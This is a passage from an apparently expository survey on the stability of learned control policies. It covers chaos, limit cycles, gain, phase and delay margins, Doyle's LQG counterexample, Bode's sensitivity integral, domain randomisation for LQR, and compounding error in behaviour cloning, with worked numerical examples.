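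Even a chaotic loop can have predictable averages. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) illustrates this with the logistic map, where two runs soon diverge but, over time, both visit any given part of the range with the same frequency. An engineer could therefore reliably estimate a chaotic policy's average reward from many runs, as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, the averages can change abruptly. For example, the logistic map is chaotic when its parameter pθ is 3.82 but settles into a cycle of three values at 3.84.

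Chaos limits how far ahead the state can be predicted. The Lyapunov time, which is the reciprocal of the exponent, is about five steps for the SAC humanoid in the table, and an error of 10⁻⁴ in measuring its state would grow to order 1 in about 48 steps. This may not matter if every state the robot might then occupy is safe, but if some of them lead to a fall, a good average score hides the risk. Young and Pugeault attribute some of the SAC humanoids' falls to unstable dynamics and report that stabilising the dynamics raised humanoid scores by 9% on average. Most of that gain comes from the running task, though, where scores varied widely between training runs.

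### Gaits as limit cycles

A walking robot is supposed to oscillate, unlike a governor, in which oscillation (hunting) is a fault. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) treats stable walking as a limit cycle and gives a standard test for stability. The analyst records the state once per cycle, for example whenever a particular foot hits the ground. The Poincaré return map takes each recorded state to the next. A repeating gait is a fixed point of this map, and it is stable if all the eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian at that point lie inside the unit circle.

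In continuous time, the largest Lyapunov exponent of an attracting limit cycle is zero, because a push along the orbit causes a shift in timing that never decays. Recording the state only at each foot strike removes this shift and leaves the deviations that the gait has to correct.

Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, applied return maps to PPO policies for a paddle that bounces a ball, a hopping robot and a humanoid. They fitted a compressed model to states recorded just before each impact and used it to estimate each region of attraction. About 99.9% of simulated starts from inside the estimated regions remained stable. For the humanoid, about 76% of starts chosen by a cruder method remained stable. The cruder test counted a start as stable if the robot stayed above a set height for 150 steps, so it detected falls but not whether the robot returned to the same gait.

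Whether a stable cycle appears can depend on the reward. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) compares two policies for a hopping quadcopter, both trained until they stopped improving. The policy with a standard reward for tracking the desired motion failed to maintain a repeatable cycle. The other policy's reward encouraged it to add energy while the leg's spring was rebounding, and its hops stayed close to a single cycle. Designers can also build the cycle into the policy. In *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025), the network's design guarantees that trajectories converge to a learned limit cycle, whatever weights training produces.

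### Loops in memory

Li and colleagues looked for cycles in the memory of recurrent policies, which carry information from one step to the next. Some policies navigated 10×10 mazes while seeing only the 3×3 cells around them, and others played Procgen games, which generate their levels automatically. Each policy was a plain recurrent network, a GRU (which uses gates to control what it remembers) or Mamba, a more recent design. The researchers trained them with PPO or evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score well.

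After a few episodes in a new maze or level, a trained agent repeats nearly the same path, and its memory traces a closed loop. Over one cycle, the memory returns to within about 10⁻⁵ of where it began. The agent usually returned to the loop quickly after a disturbance to its position or memory. Recovery took much longer in the games *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where moving opponents or fish keep changing what the agent sees.

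In paired runs over 1,000 steps, for three combinations of task, network and training method, the trained networks had negative exponents and the randomly initialised ones had positive exponents. This comparison does not isolate the effect of training on the network itself, because an untrained agent fails the task and so probably receives less regular observations.

Li and colleagues propose that episode resets act as a periodic drive. Each reset returns the agent to the same start, and the agent takes the same path, so the same observations repeat every T steps. If the memory update is contracting, each step multiplies the distance between any two memories receiving the same input by at most a factor c < 1. A full period then multiplies the distance by at most cᵀ, so within the region where this holds, every memory converges to one repeating trajectory. Their evidence for contraction is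 narrower than the theorem requires, because they checked only 50 points along the loop of a single maze agent and used an approximation that leaves out the inputs.

The proof assumes periodic observations, so it establishes only a response to periodic forcing. A network that forgets its past would also loop if it received the same sequence of observations repeatedly. On this argument, the loop is not a limit cycle of the policy alone.

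A memory loop driven by periodic observations can be a limit cycle of the policy and environment together. In the maze, the agent triggers a reset by reaching the goal, so the timing of the periodic input depends on its own actions. For the loop to sustain itself, the memory has to produce the actions that lead to the observations driving it. To test this, Li and colleagues started a network from 100,000 random memory states and replayed one recorded cycle of observations to each. Many settled into loops that produced the wrong actions, which would break the cycle in the real maze. Only a few tight clusters reproduced the recorded actions. Periodic input alone was therefore not enough to produce a self-sustaining loop, and the variety of loops shows that the memory was not contracting everywhere.

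Physical systems can also respond to the same forcing in more than one way. In *Constrained Attractor Selection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Turner and Mann (2020) trained policies to switch an oscillator between small and large swings, either of which it can settle into under the same periodic force. Once the oscillator enters the target swing's region of attraction, the policy can stop pushing, and the periodic force keeps that swing going.

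The resets remain part of the cycle, because without them the maze agent would have to find its own way back to the start. Li and colleagues did not study tasks without episodes. An experiment that removed the resets, or varied their timing, could show which loops persist. A robot's gait needs no reset because the foot strikes complete the cycle.

### Why chaos makes training harder

Policies are usually trained to increase the discounted return, a sum in which a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. In a chaotic loop, a small change δ in the policy's parameters acts much like a small push to the state. The new trajectory separates from the old one roughly as δ·e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, so the difference in reward at step t contributes about δ·e^(λt)·γᵗ to the change in the return.

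If λ is less than −ln γ, these contributions shrink over time and the return changes roughly in proportion to δ. If λ is greater, they grow until the trajectories are as far apart as the bounded region allows, which takes about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The rewards after that have a combined weight of order γᵀ. Substituting for T gives

γᵀ = δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ.

With γ = 0.99, the threshold for λ is about 0.01 per step. All the walker exponents reported for Dreamer V3 exceed it, both before and after the variance penalty. If λ is 0.1, α is about 0.1, and shrinking a parameter change by a factor of a million reduces the possible change in return by a factor of only about four. The return can then look jagged at every scale, so a gradient-based algorithm may have no meaningful slope to follow.

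Wang, Herbert and Gao proved that, under certain assumptions, this formula gives an upper bound on how rough the return can be, and they gave examples that reach the bound. A chaotic loop can still have a smooth return, since a constant reward gives a flat return under any dynamics. The return can also be rough without chaos, as in one of their examples, which starts at an unstable fixed point.

One study measured how returns changed after tiny changes to randomly drawn policies. The return varied smoothly for an inverted pendulum. For a hopper and an acrobot (a two-link pendulum with chaotic motion), it became more jagged as the discount factor γ increased, and it appeared not to be differentiable at γ = 0.99.

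Evidence about trained policies is more mixed. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) reports that the return varies in a complicated way as a single parameter of a trained humanoid policy changes, and that the gradient exceeds 10⁶ over 1,000 steps. Sustained exponential growth of only 0.014 per step would produce that much amplification. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), however, shows smooth, almost spherical peaks around policies trained with PPO and SAC. The surfaces for torque sequences fixed in advance became rougher as the sequences grew longer, as one would expect if feedback was suppressing the body's open-loop instability.

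Scale and averaging may explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Herbert and Gao moved the acrobot's parameters in steps of about 10⁻⁷, too fine to see in a plot of a whole peak. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that a humanoid's return surface looked very noisy with few samples and well behaved with many. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports that random actions also smooth the surface. But *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that this smoothing can erase a narrow peak at the best policy, as happens with a quadrotor.

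Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of returns instead of its average, because the distribution can vary smoothly from state to state even when individual trajectories diverge. Their guarantee depends on some randomness in the environment or observations, and it fails for a fully observed, deterministic chaotic system.

The training method also affects how much a policy's parameters can change before the policy fails at its task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) perturbed the parameters of trained policies until the policies failed. Those trained with evolution strategies typically tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO did, depending on the definition of failure.

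## How much change a fixed policy can tolerate

The policy u = −0.5x keeps its loop stable for any a between −0.5 and 1.5, so an engineer who expects a = 1.2 has some room for error. Control engineers measure this room with stability margins, which describe how far one property of the environment can move from its expected value before a fixed policy loses stability.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

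The gain margin is the factor by which the environment's response to an action can grow before the loop becomes unstable. If the environment is unstable on its own, the response also has a lower limit. For example, suppose x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t), with an expected b of 1. Under the policy u(t) = −0.5x(t), each deviation is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.5b at every step, so the loop is stable for b between 0.4 and 4.4. Below 0.4, the correction is too weak to offset the growth.

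The other two margins concern timing. If we cut the loop at the policy's output and feed in a steady oscillation of frequency ω, the signal that returns has a different size and lags the input. We represent both changes with a complex number L(ω), whose sign is chosen so that the returning signal is −L times the input. If L = −1 at some frequency, the returning signal equals the input, and the oscillation sustains itself once the loop is closed. The phase margin is the extra lag, as an angle, that would bring L to −1 at the frequency where L has size 1. Dividing that angle, in radians, by the frequency gives the delay margin, which is the extra delay that would have the same effect.

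The steam-engine governor from Vyshnegradsky's numerical example settles at cF = 4 and swings steadily at cF = 6, so its gain margin at cF = 4 is 1.5. With cF = 4, L has size 1 at a frequency of 1.36, and the phase margin is 23 degrees. The delay margin is therefore 0.30 units of time, about a fifteenth of one swing.

Each margin assumes that nothing else changes, so a loop can fail when its gain and delay change together, even if each change is within its own margin. For a neural policy, margins also apply only to small deviations from a fixed point. However, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) proves stability for a neural policy over a range of environment gains and a region of starting states.

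### Aggressive policies and delay

Suppose that the environment keeps whatever deviation it has, and the policy subtracts a fraction k of a reading that is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

The eigenvalues solve λᵈ(λ − 1) = −k. At the edge of stability, λ lies on the unit circle at some angle θ. Matching sizes gives k = 2·sin(θ/2), and matching angles gives θ = π/(2d + 1). The loop is therefore stable for

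0 < k < 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)).

The upper limit on k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step (d = 1) and about 0.618 with a delay of two steps. At k = 1 and d = 1, the deviation cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 because the policy keeps correcting an error that has already gone.

| k | Deviation left after one step, without delay | Longest delay with a stable loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −20% | none |
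| 0.7 | 30% | 1 step |
| 0.25 | 75% | 5 steps |
| 0.1 | 90% | 15 steps |

When there is no delay, k = 1 is the best choice because it removes any deviation in a single step. It would therefore earn the highest reward in a simulator with no delay, but the same policy would oscillate forever on a robot whose sensor readings arrive one step late.

A policy trained with perfect timing may fail with a lag of 100 milliseconds even if the simulator's physics are exactly right, according to *CALF* (2026), a framework for training policies that act over a network. In the same paper, training with a constant delay of 50 milliseconds helped only partly, because irregular delays and lost messages caused most of the drop in performance. Some robotics researchers vary the delay during training. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), for example, the simulator draws a new actuator delay of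 0 to 10 milliseconds at each reset.

Another remedy leaves the trained policy unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains a policy without delay and then deploys it with a predictor, which uses a model of the environment to compensate for a known, constant delay. In the example above, the predictor would add to the latest reading all the corrections that the policy has sent but that the reading does not yet reflect. If the model is exact, this restores the limit k < 2 for any delay. But errors in the model can now make the loop unstable. With k = 1.8 and a delay of one step, this happens if the environment responds 12% more weakly than the model predicts. Without the delay and the predictor, a weaker response would never destabilise the loop.

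### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard problem in which engineers can compute the best policy exactly. The environment follows x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t). The policy observes the whole state x and chooses the action u to minimize the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time, where the matrix Q weights deviations and R weights effort. The best policy is linear, u = −Kx.

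In continuous time, this policy has large guaranteed margins. As the control engineer Ian Postlethwaite summarised them in an online reply (Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*), the gain in each input channel can rise without limit or fall by half, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. For a single input, these margins follow because optimality keeps L at a distance of at least 1 from the point −1 at every frequency. When L has size 1, it lies on the unit circle. At the minimum distance, L, −1 and the circle's centre form an equilateral triangle, so L is always at least 60 degrees from −1 on that circle.

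Policies that act in discrete steps only approach these margins as the steps become shorter. For x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with equal weights on x² and u², the best K is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The loop then becomes unstable if the environment responds more than 3.24 times as strongly as expected. This K is also exactly the stability limit when readings arrive two steps late, so the optimal policy would oscillate forever with that delay.

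### Doyle's counterexample

The regulator's guarantee assumes that the policy observes the state exactly. If observations are partial and noisy, the best policy for the same kind of cost (the linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, problem) has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a model of the environment and correcting it with each observation, and the regulator's gain K acts on the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins, even though both parts are optimal.

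His counterexample has two state variables:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂' = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The policy observes only y. The disturbance w has intensity σ, the observation noise v has intensity 1, and the cost rate is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The designer believes that m, the strength of the environment's response, is 1. The best policy multiplies the sum of the estimates of x₁ and x₂ by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in its predicted observation, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

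The closed loop has a fourth-degree characteristic polynomial whose constant term is 1 − (m − 1)df. Stability requires this term to be positive, so m must be below 1 + 1/(df). Routh's test gives the lower limit on m. If the policy could observe both variables exactly, stability would require only m > 2/f.

| q and σ | Stable range of m, noisy observation | Stable range of m, exact observation |
|---|---|---|
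| 1 | 0.921 to 1.056 | above 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.938 to 1.0067 | above 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.9905 to 1.0001 | above 0.02 |

Raising q makes the policy with exact observation more tolerant, but raising q and σ together makes the LQG policy less tolerant. The LQG policy's upper limit is below 1.0625 for any choice of weights, because df is always above 16.

The fragility comes from the filter. When m = 1, the filter predicts the effect of every action correctly, so the actions drop out of the estimation error. For any other m, the error contains a term proportional to (m − 1)u. The policy's actions then corrupt its estimate, which leads to further wrong actions, and large values of f and d amplify both steps. The cost function averages over noise in an environment where m is exactly 1, so it does not penalize a policy that would fail at m = 1.01.

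Doyle added that environments that are stable on their own can have the same problem. He suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for fictitious noise. In his example, he designs the filter as if very strong noise entered only where the action does. This restores most of the regulator's margin but makes the policy more sensitive to real observation noise.

Doyle's counterexample matters for any policy with memory that is trained in a single noisy simulator. A perfect learning algorithm applied to his environment would find the fragile policy, because that policy is optimal there.

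### The Bode integral

Better design can recover some margin, but no linear policy can do so without limit. Let S = 1/(1 + L). At each frequency, feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by |S|, so it reduces the effect where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. A large |S| also means a small margin, because 1/|S| is the distance from L to the point −1.

In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode found that the logarithm of |S| obeys a kind of conservation law. In the form given by Frazzoli (2011), in *Lecture 16*, if L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies and the closed loop is stable, then

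∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·(p₁ + p₂ + …),

where the p's are the environment's unstable eigenvalues (and the policy's, if it has any). If there are none, the integral is zero, and any reduction in disturbances at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Unstable eigenvalues add to the amplification. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) repeats the engineer Gunter Stein's description of the law as a conservation of "sensitivity dirt", which a designer can move around but not remove.

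Real motors and sensors work only up to some frequency Ω, above which feedback has almost no effect, so a policy cannot make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over ever higher frequencies. With one unstable eigenvalue p, |S| must reach at least e^(πp/Ω) somewhere below Ω. This bound is 1.37 if Ω is ten times p and 2.85 if Ω is only three times p. If the designer also wants to cut disturbances tenfold over the lowest fifth of the range, the bound for Ω = 10p rises to 2.63. Stein made this argument in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, using the X-29, an experimental aircraft with an unstable airframe.

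The continuous-time regulator's |S| never exceeds 1 because its loop gain L falls off only as 1/ω, which adds a negative term to Bode's sensitivity integral. Lag in a real actuator or sensor makes L fall off faster. This removes the extra term, and Bode's law then applies in full. The law also applies to a neural policy for small deviations from a fixed point, whatever algorithm trained it.

### Policy gradient on the linear-quadratic problem

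Policy-gradient algorithms adjust a policy's parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the cost. Until 2018, little theory explained whether this would find the best policy even for the LQR, where the cost is not a convex function of K. There can be two stabilising gains whose average is not stabilising. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that it does. The key is a property called gradient domination:

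C(K) − C(K*) ≤ c·‖∇C(K)‖²,

where C is the cost, K* the best gain and c a constant. If the slope is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse policy. They proved convergence both for exact gradients and for gradients estimated from simulated trajectories.

The proof requires a starting policy that already stabilises the environment. For x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with equal prices, starting from x = 1, the cost of u = −Kx is

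C(K) = (1 + K²)/(1 − (1.2 − K)²)

for K between 0.2 and 2.2, and infinite elsewhere. The minimum is 1.95, at K = 0.79. A search that starts at K = 0 has no slope to follow.

*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) avoids this requirement by discounting future costs. In this example, the cost at K = 0 is finite when the discount factor γ is below 0.69, so the search can begin there and raise γ towards 1 as the policy improves. Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses discounts or short episodes, which is why it can start from a policy that falls over. With discounting, however, a finite cost no longer proves stability.

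Gradient domination fails for some policies that see only part of the state and act through a memory. One example is a policy that neither writes observations to its memory nor reads from it when choosing an action. Changing only the writing has no effect because the policy never reads the memory, and changing only the reading has no effect because the memory is empty. The gradient of the objective is therefore zero, even though the policy does nothing. If the environment is stable on its own, the objective is also finite at this policy, so gradient descent can stop there.

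### Training over randomised dynamics

Domain randomisation tries to build tolerance into training. The simulator varies properties such as mass, friction and delay, and the algorithm looks for one policy with the lowest average cost:

minimise over K the average of C(K, θ), with θ drawn from a chosen distribution,

where θ stands for the randomised properties. Classical robust control instead minimises the worst case over a set of environments.

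Suppose that a is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.6 in the example above. The policy u = −0.5x now has an infinite average cost because it fails at a = 1.6. K = 1.06 gives the lowest average cost. Its cost is 11% above the minimum at a = 1.2 and 3% above the minimum at a = 1.6, because a single policy has to cover both environments.

Randomising one property can reduce tolerance to another. With a = 1.2 and readings that arrive one step late, the loop is stable only for K between 0.2 and 1. The policy trained for a = 1.2 alone, with K = 0.79, stays stable with this delay, even at a = 1.6. The randomised policy, with K = 1.06, becomes unstable even at a = 1.2. Randomising a made the policy more aggressive, and training did not penalise the resulting loss of delay tolerance.

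#### When one policy cannot cover every variant

Sometimes no single policy of a given kind works for all the variants. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where a is 1.1 or −1.1. The policy u(t) = k·x(t) stabilises the first case only if k is between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if k is between 0.1 and 2.1, so no k works for both. But u(t) = −0.21x(t−1) stabilises both. Over two steps the environment multiplies a deviation by a², which is 1.21 whether a is positive or negative, so a correction based on the previous state has the right sign in both cases.

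Memory of this kind does not always help. For the system x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), no fixed linear policy, with any amount of memory, can stabilize both b = 1.1 and b = −1.1. The loop's characteristic polynomial at λ = 1 equals b times a number that depends only on the policy. Stability requires this value to be positive, which is impossible for both signs of b. To handle both cases, a policy would have to identify the sign of b, as policies that infer the current dynamics do.

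Fujinami and colleagues note that for three or more systems, no general procedure can compute in advance how much history a common policy needs. Their algorithm lengthens the history whenever progress stalls. On ten simulated inverted pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, the cost fell substantially only once the policy used the five most recent states. A more general form of memory was harder to train. In another example, it reached a cost of 21.8, compared with 5.1 for a policy that used the last five states.

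#### What the theory guarantees

The convergence proofs cover only very similar environments. For a near 1.2, b near 1 and equal weights on state and input, the condition in the 2025 policy-gradient paper allows the environments to differ by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) draws new environments at each step instead of reusing a fixed set, and its proof requires a spread below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Yet the single gain K = 0.79 stabilises every a from −0.2 to 1.79. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are of little help in judging the ranges that roboticists use. In Nguyen-Le and Matni's experiments, drawing new environments gave better and more consistent policies for the same amount of computing. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar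 and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) replaces gradient steps with faster updates and shortens each one to preserve stability, but it too assumes that one gain can stabilise every variant.

There is more theory on how wide the range should be when it comes from data. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the true a is 1.05, the estimate is 1.01, and control effort is heavily penalised. The best policy for the estimate is u = −0.0424x, which leaves the true system growing by 0.8% per step. Averaging over a range that includes 1.05 would rule this policy out. They propose randomising over the region that the data cannot exclude, which shrinks as data accumulate. With enough data, the excess cost falls as fast as any method allows, up to a constant factor. In simulations, randomisation also needed fewer experiments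 to stabilise the system than trusting the estimate, but they could not prove this advantage.

#### Results on robots

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested how much randomisation racing drones need. They measured the properties of a 3-inch drone and trained policies in simulators that either kept these properties fixed or varied each by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained a "general" policy on ranges wide enough to include a 5-inch drone. Each policy then flew three 12-second runs on the real 3-inch drone.

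| Randomisation | Gates passed in matching simulations | Gates passed in real flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| General | 42 | 31 |

The policy trained without randomisation earned the highest reward in simulation but failed in reality, so choosing by simulated reward would have selected the worst policy. Variation of 10% was enough to prevent this failure, and more variation mainly made the drone slower. The failure at 0% is clear, but three flights per policy on one track are too little data to confirm the small differences between 10% and 30%.

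Policies tuned to one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated runs on the other, even with 30% randomisation, because each drone's properties lay outside the range randomised around the other's. The general policy crashed in 5.4% of runs on the smaller drone and 1.2% on the larger. Giving it past states, past actions or the drone's true properties brought no clear improvement. A policy without memory could already fly both drones, so this result is consistent with the examples in which memory is essential.

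A range that is too narrow can also do more harm than one that is too wide. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's forward-speed error was 0.20 metres per second with a medium range, 0.27 with a wide one and 0.35 with a narrow one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, randomising what remains uncertain, and testing on settings and delays left out of training.

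*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that even a well-chosen range may not contain the real environment. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with a two-legged robot under conditions as extreme as a load of 80% of its own weight and an oiled floor. They recorded the robot under the new conditions, fitted a model to the recordings and retrained the policy in that model, rather than widening the range. They used several policies to collect the data because a model fitted to recordings from only one would have been unreliable in states that policy never reached.

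## Imitation errors that grow in the closed loop

Many robot policies learn by imitating an expert instead of maximising a reward. Usually a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the observations and the person's actions. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from each observation. Designers then measure the network's average error on recordings that weren't used in training.

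A policy with a tiny error on recordings of an expert can still fail in the closed loop, because the recordings contain only states that the expert visited. Each small error moves the system slightly away from those states. The next observation is less like the recorded ones, so the next error tends to be larger and moves the system further away. Researchers call this compounding error.

At each step, the learned policy and its environment together multiply a deviation by some factor, which determines how fast the deviation grows or shrinks. If the factor is 1.1, a single error of 0.001 grows to more than 0.1 after 49 steps. If the policy adds the same error at every step, the deviation passes that level 25 steps after the first error. If the factor is 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.01 even when the policy repeats the error at every step, because 0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01.

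### The older bounds

Early theory suggested that compounding error was fairly mild. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that a learned policy's extra penalty, beyond the expert's, grows at most with the square of the task's length, H. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The first mistake has at most an ε chance of coming at any given step, and it can spoil at most H steps. Summing over the H steps where it could occur gives an extra penalty of at most εH².

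With n demonstrations, such arguments give a performance gap from the expert of order H²/n. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) describes how Dylan Foster and colleagues reduced this gap to order H/n for a deterministic expert in 2024 by training the policy to give the expert's actions high probability.

These bounds require the policy to match the expert exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for chess moves or words, but a learned steering angle almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that n noiseless samples can determine a curve of limited steepness to within about 1/n, even though the learned curve misses the exact value almost everywhere. Then ε is 1, and the bound of H² is useless because the total cost can't exceed H.

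### Exponential growth in a stable environment

Simchowitz and colleagues studied continuous actions under otherwise favourable conditions. The environment and the expert are both deterministic, and the expert's action varies smoothly with the state. The learner receives n demonstrations but has no access to the environment's equations, and it cannot try out actions or get more help from the expert.

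They also assume exponential incremental stability, a form of contraction. Take two runs of the environment, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ Cρᵗ·|x(1) − x′(1)| + C·Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ·|u(k) − u′(k)|,

where the sum runs over steps k = 1 to t. The effect of any difference in the starting state or in a past action therefore fades exponentially. The assumption applies to the environment on its own and also to the environment with the expert in the loop, where u and u′ are disturbances added to the expert's actions.

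Even under these conditions, on some problems a policy can have an error of about δ on the expert's data, but its error in operation is at least of order 1.05ᴴ·δ, up to a fixed ceiling. Below that ceiling, this bound grows tenfold about every 47 steps. The result holds for every learning algorithm that produces a simple policy, including algorithms that know the cost function. A simple policy acts on the current state alone, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it has is the same in every state.

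If the environment is unstable on its own, the bound rises to order 2ᴴ·δ and applies to every kind of policy, provided the state has enough variables. Both results are worst-case. They prove that such problems exist, but don't establish how often real tasks resemble them.

### Two environments with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two environments that look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections. With one choice of the paper's free parameter, they are:

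Environment 1: x₁(t+1) = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂(t+1) = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

Environment 2: x₁(t+1) = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₂ + u₂

Both are stable without any policy, since all their eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle. Each has its own expert:

Expert 1: u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂, u₂ = 0.6x₁

Expert 2: u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂, u₂ = 0

In its own environment, each expert brings x₁ to zero in one step and multiplies x₂ by 0.2. If every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at zero. Both experts then choose u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, so the recordings are identical.

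A smooth policy that copies these recordings must behave like u₁ = k·x₁ − 0.6x₂ for small deviations, but the data do not determine k. Under this policy, each step multiplies x₁ by k + 1.4 in environment 1 and by k − 0.9 in environment 2. These factors differ by 2.3, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, k = −0.25, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, and a deviation in x₁ then grows from 0.001 to more than 0.1 in magnitude after 33 steps.

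A policy that did nothing would be stable in both environments, but it would not copy the expert. In environment 1, x₁ would grow on its own, but it also pushes x₂ in the direction that pulls x₁ back. The expert cancels this pull with the term −0.6x₂ and replaces it with its own correction, −1.4x₁, but only the cancellation appears in the recordings.

With noiseless data, a learner could fit these linear rules exactly on the line x₁ = 0, and no deviation would arise. In the full proof, some demonstrations therefore start in a separate region where the expert's action follows an unknown nonlinear function. Any policy learned from finitely many samples makes a small error there, and this error becomes a deviation in x₁.

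In simulations of this construction, the cloned policy's error on held-out data fell during training, but its error in operation rose. Random actions caused less drift than any learned policy because they did not feed deviations back into the loop.

If the learned policy keeps the loop incrementally stable, its error in operation is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, however long the task runs. For example, if the scalar loop multiplies deviations by 0.9 at each step, the constant is 10. One cannot tell from the held-out error whether the policy keeps the loop incrementally stable.

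### Action chunking

One way to avoid the bound is to observe less often. With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. Such a policy doesn't meet the definition of a simple policy, because most of its actions depend on an earlier state.

Suppose the environment alone multiplies a deviation x by 0.8 at each step, and the learned policy wrongly adds 0.4x. If the policy observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Suppose instead that the policy plans a chunk of actions in advance and wrongly predicts that the deviation will halve at each step. Its planned actions are then 0.4x, 0.2x, 0.1x and so on, and as they shrink, the environment's damping outweighs them. After a chunk of three actions the deviation is still 1.03 times its original size, but after four it is 0.87 times and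 after eight it is 0.39 times. With an observation at every step, it would be 4.3 times its original size after eight steps.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the environment is incrementally stable on its own, and the policy would be stable in the environment implied by its predictions, then long enough action chunks keep the policy's error in operation within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data. The implied environment need not resemble the real one. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants, but it becomes large when disturbances fade slowly.

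They tested this on a simulated robot that has to hang up a tool, with demonstrations from a deterministic expert that observed the full state. Success rose sharply when the policy executed slightly longer chunks. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action helped much less. On the simulated cheetah, which is unstable without feedback, chunking made performance far worse. Many robot arms are better suited to chunking because their actions are target positions, which a fast built-in controller tracks.

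#### Is chunking itself necessary?

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated manipulation tasks, with the best chunk length or delay. In the last column, the policy draws a new delay at random at each step.

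| Task | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

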